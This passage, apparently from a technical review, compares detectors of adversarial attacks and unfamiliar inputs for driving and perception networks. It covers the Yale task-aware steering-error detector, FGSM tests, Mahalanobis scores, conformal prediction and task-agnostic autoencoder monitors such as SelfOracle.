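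In 2019 the group saw SSIM's low sensitivity to brightness as a benefit, because convolutional networks tend to be less affected by brightness changes than by noise. Their tests a year later showed that the steering error grew as the images became brighter. Choosing a similarity measure in advance means guessing which changes the network can tolerate, and because that guess may be wrong, there is good reason to estimate the error directly.

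### The 2020 detector, step by step

The new detector takes two inputs from the steering network, the saliency map and the ten activations in the last hidden layer, from which the final unit computes the angle. A convolutional layer with 4×4 filters, a pooling step and a layer of 256 units process the map, and a small fully connected layer processes the ten activations. The detector joins the two results, and a last layer turns them into a single number that estimates $n(x)$.

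Chen and colleagues train the steering network and the detector in parallel. For each batch of road images, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The steering network predicts the angles, and ordinary training on the squared error updates its weights.
2. VisualBackProp makes a saliency map of each image from the network in its current state, and the procedure copies out the ten activations.
3. The detector estimates the steering error from the map and the activations. The driver's recorded angle gives the true error, and training moves the estimate towards it.
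4. FGSM alters the same images with ε = 0.02.
5. The steering network processes the altered images, and the detector trains on the maps, activations and errors that result.

The detector therefore sees one attacked image for every clean one, with the driver's angle as the correct answer for both.

The steering network receives no gradient from the detector and never trains on the attacked images. It therefore steers as accurately, and is as easy to attack, as it would be without the detector.

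Parallel training gives the detector a wider range of errors to learn from. Early in training, the steering network makes large errors even on clean images. By the end, most of its errors on those images are small, so a detector that started training only then would get few examples of large errors other than those caused by attacks.

Chen and colleagues again set the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile, this time of the estimated errors for the training images. They add that the scores of familiar and novel images were so far apart that they hardly needed a threshold. The percentile rule is an odd choice for this kind of score, because an estimated steering error has a direct meaning. An engineer could set the alarm at the largest error the car can tolerate, say 5 degrees. Under the percentile rule, the detector flags about 1% of the training images even if the network steers all of them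 well.

### Why the map and the ten numbers might expose an attack

The ten activations determine the predicted angle exactly, because the final unit only adds them up with fixed weights. The detector doesn't have the correct angle, so in effect it makes a rough estimate from the saliency map and compares that with the network's prediction.

Suppose the attacked road image still produces a map of a straight lane edge. In training, such maps occurred with activations for an angle near 0. Now the activations encode 26 degrees, so the detector should estimate a large error. Chen and colleagues expect this kind of mismatch between map and prediction to reveal attacks. An image from a different environment should be detectable from the map itself, which would look unlike any normal one.

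This partly answers the worry about VisualBackProp. An attack that works through the fully connected layers and leaves the map unchanged is easier to detect, because the map still shows the real road. The reasoning fails if the attack also changes the map into one that suits a sharp bend, because the map and the prediction would then be consistent.

The detector could also do well in training in an easier way, by learning to recognise the attack's fine pixel pattern and giving a high score whenever it appears, without assessing the steering. Every attacked image it sees in training has the same kind of pattern, with each pixel shifted up or down by 0.02, and nearly all of these images come with large errors. The saliency map could contain the pattern, because the last multiplication brings in the sharp feature map of the first layer.

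### Tests on three driving datasets

The researchers used the Udacity images, a similar number from a public dataset by the driving company Comma.ai, and images from a model car on their indoor track. They compared their detector with four others: an autoencoder and a VAE on the photographs, and one of each on the saliency maps.

They first trained each of five detectors on one dataset and tested it on another, using six pairings of datasets. In 21 of the 30 combinations, the detector flagged every image from the other dataset. In seven it flagged none, and in the other two it flagged 39% and 5%. After training on Comma.ai, for example, all five detectors flagged every Udacity image, and four flagged every indoor image. The fifth, the VAE on saliency maps, flagged 5% of the indoor images. The plain autoencoder trained on Udacity flagged no indoor images, because the indoor track is so visually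 simple that the autoencoder rebuilt it more accurately than its own training images.

Chen and colleagues conclude only that their detector did as well as the others here, and they describe the datasets as fairly easy to tell apart. The test also doesn't check half of their argument, because it counts an image as novel based on the dataset it came from, whether or not the network steered correctly on it. A detector that was far too quick to flag harmless differences would still get a perfect score.

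The attack tests are the ones that favour the task-aware detector. As ε increased, the steering error grew and so did the detector's estimate of it. The two plain autoencoders gave attacked and clean images largely overlapping scores. Saliency maps reduced the overlap somewhat, but it was still significant. The task-aware detector separated the two groups most clearly.

In another test, the researchers brightened the images by up to 50%. The steering error again rose, and the detector's estimate rose with it, but the autoencoders' reconstruction errors did not reflect the change. Chen and colleagues suggest that mean squared error is insensitive to brightness. That seems to conflict with their own 2019 example, in which brightening an image raised the mean squared error about as much as noise did. Perhaps the autoencoders reproduced the added brightness, so their outputs still matched the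 inputs.

Finally, they removed parts of the detector one at a time. One variant took the photograph as input instead of the saliency map, along with the ten activations. Another was trained without attacked images. In a third, the steering network was fully trained before the detector's training began. Most of the variants did equally well on images from other datasets, so the comparison used attacks. The full detector separated attacked from clean images better than any of the three variants.

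### Information from the network, or practice on attacks?

Chen and colleagues write that the autoencoders fail on attacks because they are not task-aware. But the task-aware detector had also trained on FGSM images and the autoencoders had not. Sorting the detectors by both differences shows the gap:

| | Clean training images only | FGSM images in training too |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the photograph | Autoencoder, VAE | Not tested |
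| Uses the steering network | Autoencoder and VAE on saliency maps; variant without attack training | Full detector; variant with the photograph in place of the map |

A detector that takes only the photograph as input but was trained on attacks would show how much of the success comes from that training. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, had already built one for image classifiers. They trained a separate network to distinguish clean images from FGSM images. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.03 in training, it correctly passed 99.96% of clean images and caught 99.97% of attacked ones. At run time it used nothing from the classifier under attack, although the FGSM images in its training set came from attacks on that classifier.

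So training alone can produce near-perfect detection of FGSM, at least on small photographs of objects. The result might be different for road images, but it means good separation in the Yale histograms doesn't prove that the saliency map or the activations were needed.

In the same experiment, when Gong and colleagues lowered the attack size ε from 0.03 to 0.01, their detector caught 0.3% of the attacked images. It also failed on an attack that changes a few pixels a lot instead of all pixels a little, until they added examples of that attack to its training data.

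Giving a detector information from the network doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained a detector on images together with saliency maps computed from the classifier's gradients. On CIFAR-10, it correctly identified 98% of both clean and FGSM images. But when they trained it on the largest of four attack sizes and tested it on the smallest, its accuracy dropped to 58%. The Yale detector was trained at ε = 0.02, twenty times the size of the attack in the 26-degree example.

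The variant without attack training only partly separates the two explanations. It had the same information from the network as the full detector but did worse, so training on attacks contributed something. Comparing this variant with the plain autoencoders, which also never saw an attack, would help show what the network's information contributed, but Chen and colleagues give no figures for the overlap in either case. Even with figures, the comparison would be imperfect, because the variant learned from steering errors while the autoencoders learned only to copy images.

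The paper's fairest evidence for task-awareness is more modest, and comes from comparing an autoencoder trained on saliency maps with one trained on photographs. Both were trained in the same way, without attacks. The saliency maps helped, but not enough for reliable detection. The brightness test also supports task-awareness, since the detector gave brightened images higher scores without having trained on any.

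### Other limits of the attack tests

Chen and colleagues report the attack results as histograms and curves, without a detection rate at any false alarm rate. It's also unclear how well the detector would work on new roads. They describe the attacked images as altered copies of images from the training dataset, so the detector was probably trained on attacked versions of the same frames. New frames would be a harder test, for both clean and attacked images.

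The comparison left out the strongest earlier detector, because the autoencoders it tested on saliency maps used mean squared error instead of SSIM. The group had found in 2019 that SSIM could pick out noisy images where mean squared error could not. An FGSM pattern is not random noise, but it is a fine-grained change of the kind SSIM detects well.

Storing the image in 8 bits would erase the attack's 0.001 change in the 26-degree example if pixels run from 0 to 1, as they do in the 2019 paper. It would also erase the change if pixels run from −1 to 1, because each 8-bit step is then twice as large.

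Other researchers take pixel rounding into account. In their best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues chose ε = 0.007 because it matched the smallest step of an 8-bit image after their network converted the pixels to real numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) rounds every pixel to a whole number before measuring whether its attacks succeed. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) warns that rounding is "likely to kill" a small change.

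An attacker who can alter the image inside the car's software, after the camera has digitised it, might find it simpler to overwrite the steering angle, and no detector that reads the image would catch that. This objection doesn't apply to attacks at ε = 0.02, which survive rounding. But the histograms have no stated ε, so it's hard to say how realistic the attacks they show were.

The researchers also did not try an adaptive attack. They used FGSM to push the steering angle away from the correct one, without accounting for the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for a change that makes the angle wrong while keeping the estimated error low.

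### A comparison that would settle the question

A 2026 comparison by Advani and colleagues could serve as a template, though it concerns natural errors rather than attacks. They asked whether a monitor that already has a driving network's outputs also needs its internal features. They kept the definition of failure, the test frames, the type of classifier and the training procedure fixed, then added the internal features to see whether the monitor improved.

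For the lane-mapping network, a monitor using only internal features reached an AUROC of 0.780, and one using only outputs reached 0.825. Adding the internal features to the second monitor changed its AUROC by −0.0135 (95% interval −0.0347 to 0.0080), so there was no clear gain. For a network that plans the car's path, the AUROC was 0.868 with internal features and 0.924 with the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path. Without the output-based monitors for comparison, the internal features would have seemed necessary.

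Current results are mixed. In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) predicted driving failures up to two seconds ahead from a network's internal features with an AUROC of 0.833, against 0.715 for their best output-based monitor, but they caution that this does not establish a general ranking. Neither result shows how a task-agnostic detector would have done, because these monitors all read the driving network's features or outputs. Even the novelty scores that Advani and colleagues fitted without failure labels do so. On the lane-mapping network, those scores reached at most 0.729, below every monitor that had learned from failures.

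The equivalent experiment for the Yale detector would fill the empty cell in the table. It would use one steering network and four error estimators of similar size. Two would take only the photograph as input, and two would also take the saliency map and the ten activations. One of each pair would be trained on FGSM images. If the photograph-only estimator with this training caught as many attacks as the full detector with the same training, the training would explain the full detector's success. If the estimators that use the network caught more attacks both with and without the training, Chen and colleagues would be right about task-awareness. Even the photograph-only estimators would learn from the steering network's errors, so the comparison should also include a strictly task-agnostic detector, such as an autoencoder with SSIM.

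The test frames should come from drives that none of the detectors trained on, and every attacked image should be rounded to 8 bits. Some attacks should be smaller than those in training, and some should use a different method. Each detector's score would be the share of badly steered frames it catches when all the detectors raise false alarms on the same share of correctly steered frames.

A simple additional test would show whether a detector estimates the steering error or recognises the attack's pattern. The experimenter randomly flips the sign of an FGSM change at each pixel. The image changes by as much as before, but the effects on the steering angle mostly cancel out. A detector that estimates the error should give this image a low score, while one that recognises the pattern will probably flag it.

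## Other detectors that use the network's features or predictions

The Yale detector estimates the steering error from a saliency map and ten activations. Other task-aware detectors can, for example, learn from the network's past mistakes without a saliency map, or check whether the network's features form a familiar pattern. These methods detect different things, so success with one is weak evidence that the others work.

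### Predicting errors from past mistakes

Two years before the Yale detector, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool trained a network to predict when a driving network would fail (*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, 2018). The driving network took four video frames and the car's recent speeds and steering angles, and predicted a speed and a steering angle. A prediction counted as a failure if either value differed too much from what the human driver did, for example by 10 degrees or 5 km/h. The failure predictor took the same inputs, shared all but its last layers with the driving network, and labelled the next two seconds "safe" or "hazardous", so that a person would have time to take over.

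Hecker and colleagues split about 150,000 recorded sequences into three equal parts so that the predictor would have realistic errors to learn from. They trained the driving network on one part, trained the predictor on the driving network's errors in another, and used the third for testing.

The predictor chose better moments for a person to drive than a scheme that handed over control at regular intervals. With a person driving 10% of the time, it improved safety over that scheme by 52.5% when a failure was defined as an error of 10 degrees or 5 km/h, but by only 6.9% when it was defined as 5 degrees or 2 km/h. Hecker and colleagues suspect that small variations in human driving make failures less distinct under the stricter definition.

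Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained one error predictor on VisualBackProp saliency maps and another on the camera images, a comparison directly relevant to the Yale detector. The steering network was PilotNet, whose design is close to that of the running example. They used a weakly trained copy to produce the maps and errors, because an accurate network would have made too few mistakes for the predictors to learn from. A steering error above 5 degrees counted as a failure.

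For steering angles up to 30 degrees, the predictor with saliency maps caught 42% of failures and the one with camera images caught 18%. The rates were closer for angles of 30 to 60 degrees, at 56% and 51%, and both caught 68% for 60 to 90 degrees. This supports the Yale group's choice of input, but Mohseni and colleagues call the results preliminary. They also give no false alarm rates, so the predictor with saliency maps may have caught more failures only because it raised more alarms.

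An error predictor can also score well by recognising difficult kinds of road. In the planning network that Advani and colleagues studied, errors in the car's heading were rare on straight roads and common in turns. A monitor that used only the driving command, such as "turn left", reached an AUROC of 0.795 for these errors. On strongly curved paths, where most of the errors happened, every monitor performed close to chance. Hecker's driving network likewise failed mostly at intersections, in sharp corners and in heavy traffic. An attack can make a network fail on an easy, straight road, so recognising difficult roads would not help to detect it. Neither of the early studies tested attacks.

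More recent work attaches an error predictor to a finished planner, which is a network that turns camera images into a path for the car. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) left the planner unchanged and trained a small network, RiskMonitor, to predict whether the planned path would hit another road user. One version used only the planner's internal vectors, which describe the other road users and the car's own plan. Another also used the positions of the predicted paths relative to the plan, and did significantly better on recorded drives. For the planner that Advani and colleagues studied, however, the planned path and driving command alone predicted failures slightly worse than the internal features did (an AUROC of 0.815 against 0.844). Adding the car's own motion to the path and command raised their AUROC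 to 0.900.

On recorded drives, with the threshold set to catch half of the collisions, 46.5% to 63.1% of the better version's alarms were correct, depending on the planner. In a simulator of dangerous situations, 95.0% were correct, but about half of the samples there involved a collision, which makes a correct alarm much more likely. Xiong and colleagues then made the simulated car brake to a stop at each alarm. The collision rate of one planner, UniAD, fell from 63.9% to 23.7%, or to 26.5% with the version that used only internal vectors.

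### Modelling the image and the prediction together

An attack on the steering network makes its prediction disagree with the road in the image. Cai, Li and Koutsoukos (*Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression*, 2020) tried to detect this kind of disagreement by combining the predictor and the autoencoder in one network. Their network estimated the distance to a stopped car from a camera image for a simulated emergency braking system.

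The distance predictor shares the convolutional layers of the VAE's encoder, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the encoder's code. Training also pulls each image's code towards codes typical of the predicted distance, so images of nearby and distant cars end up in different regions of the code space.

Suppose an attack makes the network estimate that a car 20 metres away is 100 metres away. The attack also tends to move the code into the region for distant cars, so the decoder produces an image of a distant car. The attacked image still shows a nearby car, so the reconstruction error is large. The score doesn't use the predicted distance directly, so the method works only if the attack moves the code as well as changing the prediction. An attack that changed the estimate by only a few metres would probably move the code less and be harder to detect.

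To decide how large an error is too large, Cai and colleagues used conformal prediction, a method for turning any novelty score into a probability statement. It needs a calibration set of ordinary images that the network did not train on. If these have scores $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$ and a new image has score $\alpha$, the new image's p-value is the share of calibration images that are at least as strange:

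$$p = \frac{|\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha\}|}{n}$$

If 4 of 1,000 calibration images have an error at least as large as the new one, $p$ is 0.004. If the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would make no statistical difference, $p$ is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An alarm at $p < 0.01$ then goes off on about 1% of in-distribution images, however good or bad the score is. Conformal prediction therefore limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch anything.

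Conformal prediction can also put an interval around a prediction, as in *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that help to maintain machines. The calibration scores are then the network's errors, $|y_i - f(x_i)|$. With 999 calibration images and a target of 99%, the half-width of the interval is the 990th smallest error. If that error were 6 degrees, the steering network's prediction plus or minus 6 degrees would contain the correct angle at least 99% of the time on images exchangeable with the calibration images. An attacker's images are not exchangeable with them, so, as *ConfGuard* points out, the guarantee does not hold under attack. In the running example, the interval would run from 20 to 32 degrees and miss the correct angle, 0.

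A single p-value makes a jumpy alarm, so Cai and colleagues drew several codes for each frame, rebuilt the image from each, and combined the resulting p-values $p_1, \dots, p_N$ into one number:

$$M = \int_0^1 s^N \left(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N\right)^{s-1} ds$$

Here $s$ is the variable of integration. Ten p-values of 0.5 give an $M$ of about 0.2, and ten of 0.01 give about 180 million. The detector then adds the logarithm of $M$ for each frame to a running total, subtracts a constant each time so that ordinary frames don't accumulate, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The theory behind $M$ requires independent p-values, but these come from the same frame, so one unusual but harmless frame can make all ten small. The constant and the threshold therefore have to come from trial runs.

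The attack used FGSM with ε = 0.02 to push the predicted distance towards 100 metres. In Cai and colleagues' example, the estimate was soon off by almost 20 metres and the car crashed. Over 100 normal and 100 attacked drives, the detector raised no false alarms and missed no attacks at any of the six settings tested. The average detection delay was between one and nine frames, or at most 0.45 seconds. A new frame arrived every 50 milliseconds. The slowest version, with 20 codes per frame, took 76 milliseconds to process each one, which was too slow to keep up, but the version with five codes took 19.

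These are excellent results for one attack in one simulator. They don't show that using the prediction helped, because Cai and colleagues didn't compare the method with a detector that used only the image. They had built such a detector earlier, with a separate VAE, but left the comparison for future work. The method also can't monitor an existing steering network, because the predictor and the autoencoder have to be trained together.

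### Measuring distance from familiar features

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a score that works with a finished classifier. The score uses the Mahalanobis distance, which, unlike a straight-line distance, takes into account how the features normally vary together. Let $f(x)$ be the list of features that the network computes for image $x$. For each class $c$, the engineer averages the features of its training images to get $\hat\mu_c$, and then computes one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ for all classes. The score is

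$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\left(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\right)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} \left(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\right)$$

The score is 0 for an image exactly at a class average and becomes more negative as the image moves away from every class, so a low score means high novelty.

Take a classifier with only two features and a class whose average is (0, 0). Each feature has a variance of 1, and the two nearly always rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.9:

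$$\hat\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An image with features (2, 2) is 2.8 units from the average in a straight line, and one with features (1, −1) is only 1.4 units away. But the first image follows the usual pattern, in which the two features rise together, and scores −4.2, while the second breaks it and scores −20. An attack that raises one feature without the other could therefore stand out even if neither value is unusual by itself.

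The score can miss adversarial inputs because it measures the distance to the closest class, whichever class that is. If an attack moves a picture of a cat to the middle of the features for dogs, the score is close to 0. Lee and colleagues reduce this risk by using a weighted sum of scores from several layers of the network. Scores from early layers were often better than the final layer's score at detecting images made by DeepFool.

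Choosing those weights took examples of attacks. Lee and colleagues learned them either from the attack they were about to test or from FGSM alone. These are the AUROCs for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Weights learned from the same attack | Weights learned from FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Basic iterative method (repeated FGSM steps) | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool | 0.916 | 0.781 |
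| Carlini–Wagner (a search for the smallest change that works) | 0.958 | 0.939 |

A detector trained on FGSM examples worked well against two of the other attacks but poorly against DeepFool. For a network trained on house numbers, the AUROC for DeepFool fell from 0.957 to 0.722. According to *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), most later users have dropped the early layers and the weights given to them, and keep only the features just before the output. This removes the need for attack examples, but it also discards the layers that helped most against DeepFool.

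Müller and Hein explain why the simpler score works well for some networks and badly for others. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it missed 31.3% of unfamiliar ones for one vision transformer and 58.2% for another that classified more accurately. The formula assumes that the features of every class have the same bell-shaped spread. In the second network, the length of the feature vector varied far more than this allows, and the score tended to accept any image with a short vector, often including plain black images. Rescaling every feature vector to length 1 before computing the distance improved detection consistently across 44 networks. These tests did not include attacks.

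Unusual features don't always mean a wrong prediction either. For the planner that Advani and colleagues studied, using the novelty of its image features to predict failures gave an AUROC of 0.500, no better than guessing, and using the novelty of its overhead map of the scene gave 0.526. A monitor trained on failures reached 0.844 using the planner's later features. For the lane-mapping network, where they could compare both approaches on the same features, training on failures raised the AUROC only from 0.729 to 0.773.

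A steering network has no classes, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. An engineer could group the training images by steering angle and treat each group as a class. Measuring the distance from an input's features to the group for the predicted angle, instead of to the closest group, would then test whether those features match the prediction.

### Comparing two outputs of one network

Another check uses a network that performs two tasks on the same image. In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, Klingner, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used a network that labels each pixel as road, car and so on, and also estimates the distance to what it shows. The outline of a car should appear in the image, the labels and the distances. An attack rarely damages both outputs in the same way, so the outlines usually stop lining up.

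The detector extracts the edges from all three and compares each pair using the structural similarity index, which the Yale group also used in 2019. It raises an alarm if at least two of the three similarities fall below their thresholds. Klingner and colleagues set these thresholds on clean images to give a false alarm rate of 5%, so they didn't need attacked images or a record of errors. But they added a term to the network's training that rewards matching edges, which made the detector more sensitive.

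The detector caught strong attacks much more often than weak ones. On Cityscapes, a set of street images, it caught all FGSM images at strength 4 (presumably in grey levels out of 255), 43% at strength 2 and 9% at strength 1. On KITTI, another driving dataset, it caught 97% at strength 8, 42% at strength 4 and 6% at strength 1. A detector that flagged images at random would catch 5%. At strength 4 and below, the PGD attack could seriously damage the outputs while mostly escaping detection. Klingner and colleagues conclude that the network itself has to withstand changes of that size. They also tried attacks designed to keep the edges consistent, and the detection rates hardly changed.

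The detector may be reacting partly to the noise in the image and not only to the damaged outputs. On KITTI, it caught random noise about as often as FGSM (49% against 42% at strength 4). Noise adds false edges to the image, and two of the three comparisons use the image, so in principle noise could trigger an alarm even if both outputs were correct. The third comparison, between labels and distances, doesn't have this problem.

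The steering network outputs a single number, so there is no second output to compare it with. The network would need to perform another task, such as locating the lane marking, whose result constrains the steering angle.

### Checking that the necessary features are present

Valentin and colleagues' landing system finds the four corners of a runway. Their detector checks for features that the prediction needs, rather than for anything unusual. The network divides the image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. A separate algorithm then finds 512 recurring patterns in these descriptions and expresses each patch as a combination of at most eight of them.

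The dataset contains runway images from two simulators and two satellite services. Valentin and colleagues call a pattern "contentful" if it appears about equally often in all four sources, and "stylistic" if it is concentrated in some of them. Each group makes up half of the patterns. By their measure, contentful patterns accounted for about 82% of the network's reliance. Relying on these patterns doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a version trained from scratch relied on them almost as much (80%) but had a median error of 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9.

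The monitor estimates the probability that the image is usable from a list of patterns that are present ($a_j = 1$) or absent ($a_j = 0$):

$$\hat{p} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j\Big), \qquad b \le 0, \quad \beta_j \ge 0$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Since $b$ can't be positive, the monitor rejects an image by default, and each pattern it finds can only raise the probability. A penalty on the weights $\beta_j$ sets most of them to zero, leaving about 34 of the 512 patterns, 78% of them contentful. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 with these patterns.

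The test was much easier than catching a wrong prediction. Valentin and colleagues made the good images by cropping photographs around the runway, and the bad ones by cropping the same photographs so that all four of the runway's corners lay outside the frame. The AUROC therefore measures how well the monitor distinguishes images with a runway from images without one. An attack that moved a predicted corner by ten pixels could leave all 34 patterns in place. The presence of a pattern never lowers the monitor's confidence, so an attack that created a false runway edge could even raise it.

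### Knowing the task without access to the network

A monitor can also estimate whether the task is going well without any information from the network that performs it. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) presents one for robot arms. This monitor receives the written instruction and recent camera images, and outputs the current phase of the task, the probability that something has gone wrong, and the probability that the task is complete. It can work with different controllers because it needs nothing from inside them.

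The model first learned from 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings by predicting how the scene would change after each command. It then trained on a small set of recordings in which people had marked the phases, failures and completions. With 52 of these labelled recordings, it recognised phases better than two competing models but detected failures less well than one of them. Its average precision for failures, which summarises how many alarms are correct across all thresholds, was 46%, against 59% for that competitor. With 100 labelled recordings, it led by 72% to 68%.

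The monitor caught 15 of 18 failures in 40 trials of a real robot packing reels, and 11 of 12 in 40 simulated sorting trials. It triggered no needless recoveries in either set. Both sets of trials are small, and Ajith and colleagues did not include adversarial inputs.

RoboMonitor is task-aware, since it learned from examples of success and failure at particular tasks, but in a looser sense than the Yale detector. It checks the result of an action, so if an attack makes a robot miss its grasp, the empty gripper is visible however subtle the attack was. But the monitor can raise an alarm only after the robot has acted, and each check takes about 0.2 seconds. That delay is fine for packing reels, but a car at 100 km/h travels more than five metres in that time. The attacked image might also mislead the monitor, although a perturbation computed for the controller's weights would probably affect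 the monitor less than the controller.

### What each detector needs

In this table, "labels" means the correct answers or other annotations that a detector needs, including those used to train a network built together with the detector.

| Detector | Labels | Attack examples | Access to the network | Tested on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure predictor (Hecker and colleagues) | Driver's speed and steering angle on separate recordings | No | Its errors in training; shared layers | No |
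| Error predictor on saliency maps (Mohseni and colleagues) | Driver's steering angle | No | Its errors in training; feature maps | No |
| RiskMonitor (Xiong and colleagues) | Whether each planned path leads to a collision | No | Internal vectors; predicted and planned paths in one version | No |
| VAE for regression (Cai and colleagues) | True distances | No | Trained as one network with the predictor | FGSM |
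| Mahalanobis score, several layers (Lee and colleagues) | Classes | Yes, to weight the layers | Features and gradients | Four attacks |
| Mahalanobis score, rescaled last features (Müller and Hein) | Classes | No | Features | No |
| Edge consistency (Klingner and colleagues) | None beyond those for the network's own tasks | No | Outputs; extra training term for best results | FGSM, PGD and others |
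| Presence of runway features (Valentin and colleagues) | Runway corners, to make the two kinds of crop | No | Features | No |
| RoboMonitor (Ajith and colleagues) | Phases, failures and completions in 52 or 100 recordings | No | None | No |

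## The case for detectors that ignore the task

Nearly all the task-aware detectors described so far are tied to a particular network, so an engineer who retrains the steering network may have to refit its detector too. A task-agnostic detector needs only images, so it is easier to build and reuse. It also does not miss something just because the network does.

"Task-agnostic" also has a second meaning. In *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection*, Dua, Yang and colleagues (2022) use it for a score that suits many types of task, from classifying images to predicting a person's age. They compute the score from the task network's own features, so it is task-aware despite the name.

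### What independence is worth

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) describes SelfOracle, an autoencoder that reconstructs front-camera images and raises an alarm when the reconstruction error passes a threshold. The engineer sets the threshold using a smooth curve fitted to the errors from normal driving. The researchers tested SelfOracle in 72 simulations with rain, snow and darkness that the driving networks had not trained on. It predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions.

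A detector that ignores the task can be built without labelling failures or generating attacks. Stocco and colleagues point out that engineers don't know in advance which unexpected conditions a car will meet. If they did, they would use them to train a better driving network. A detector that learns from known failures may do worse on new ones, as Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis score did on DeepFool attacks after its weights were learned from FGSM attacks.

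One task-agnostic detector can also serve several networks, such as one for steering and one for finding pedestrians, if they use the same camera and training images. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, adds that a separate safety team can build such a detector later. When a network and its detector are trained together, any change to the detector means retraining the network.

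The main benefit is that the detector doesn't share the network's faults. Suppose the steering network responds only to a long bright edge. A photograph of a canal bank might then produce a normal saliency map and normal activations, because the network doesn't use the features that distinguish a canal from a road. An autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole picture, including the water, and may do so badly enough to flag the photograph as novel.

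The survey calls this independence a "double-edged sword" because it is hard to anticipate a network's errors without inspecting the network. If a memory fault corrupted the steering network's weights, the camera image would not change, so SelfOracle would raise no alarm. According to *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), the main criticism of SelfOracle is that its only connection with the driving network is the training set. Sharing a training set can also cause SelfOracle to miss errors. If the set included rain images with bad steering labels, the network would steer badly in rain, but the autoencoder would treat rain as familiar. The survey recommends input monitoring where engineers have clearly defined the operating conditions and the network is reliably correct within them.

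A detector that reads only the image can also reject it before the network runs. Dario and colleagues run such detectors first and check the network's features or output afterwards. The time saved may be small for a car, since VisualBackProp is fast. But a rejected frame never produces a steering angle that another component could act on by mistake.

Proponents of looking only at input data argue that an alarm based on a network's features is ambiguous. Those features contain information about both the image and how the network interpreted it, so when they look abnormal, nobody can be sure whether the image was unfamiliar or the network misread a familiar one. The repair depends on the cause, and could mean cleaning a dirty lens or improving the network.

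The cause of an alarm is clearer with some scores than with others. An alarm about excessive brightness identifies the problem, whereas an autoencoder's alarm may come from an unfamiliar road or from a familiar one that it reconstructs badly, as happened with the blurry copies of Mountain View. Dario and colleagues also don't expect input monitors to catch adversarial attacks, and assign that job to monitors that read the network's features or output. Their argument is a good reason to have a task-agnostic detector, but not to rely on it against adversarial attacks.

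### What a network has no reason to learn

The canal example assumes that a network learns what helps with its task and may ignore the rest. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this assumption to argue generally against using such networks to detect foreign inputs. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. A feature such as fur is enough to separate cats from airplanes and trucks, so the network did not need to learn how cats differ from dogs. The features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

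To find out how much of this kind of failure a better score could avoid, Li and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and extracted the features of both ImageNet photographs and foreign ones. They then trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", to separate the two groups, and tested it on images it had not seen. A real detector has no foreign images to learn from, so they treat the oracle's AUROC as the best that any detector using those features could achieve. The rest, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, is the irreducible error.

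On photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes, even the largest network tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, had an irreducible error above 5%. "Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might separate images that a linear one can't.

Real detectors did worse than the oracle, partly because most features are irrelevant to any given kind of foreign image. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that helped with one foreign set could hurt with another, so an engineer can't choose them without knowing what kind of foreign images the network will receive.

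Scores based on the network's confidence also did badly. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet networks on three sets of foreign images, setting each threshold to accept 95% of ImageNet images. The probability of the top class missed 66.5% of the foreign images on average, and three similar scores each missed more than 60%. In a newer test, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), every combination of supervised network and detector accepted most of the foreign images at that threshold.

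Some bad results come from flawed tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "foreign" set included a class that the network had trained on. Fixing this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still finds the same kind of gap between an oracle and real detectors.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, proved a version of the argument for networks that train on a single kind of image, as the steering network does. They divide an image's features into class features $x_y$, which determine the label, and domain features $x_d$, which show what kind of picture it is. They assume that the two are independent. Since every training image is a road photograph, $x_d$ never helps with the prediction. If training discards all information that doesn't help, the network's internal features $z$ satisfy

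$$I(x_d; z) = 0$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A value of zero means the internal features carry no information about whether the picture shows a road. Real training doesn't discard all of this information, so the theorem describes an ideal case.

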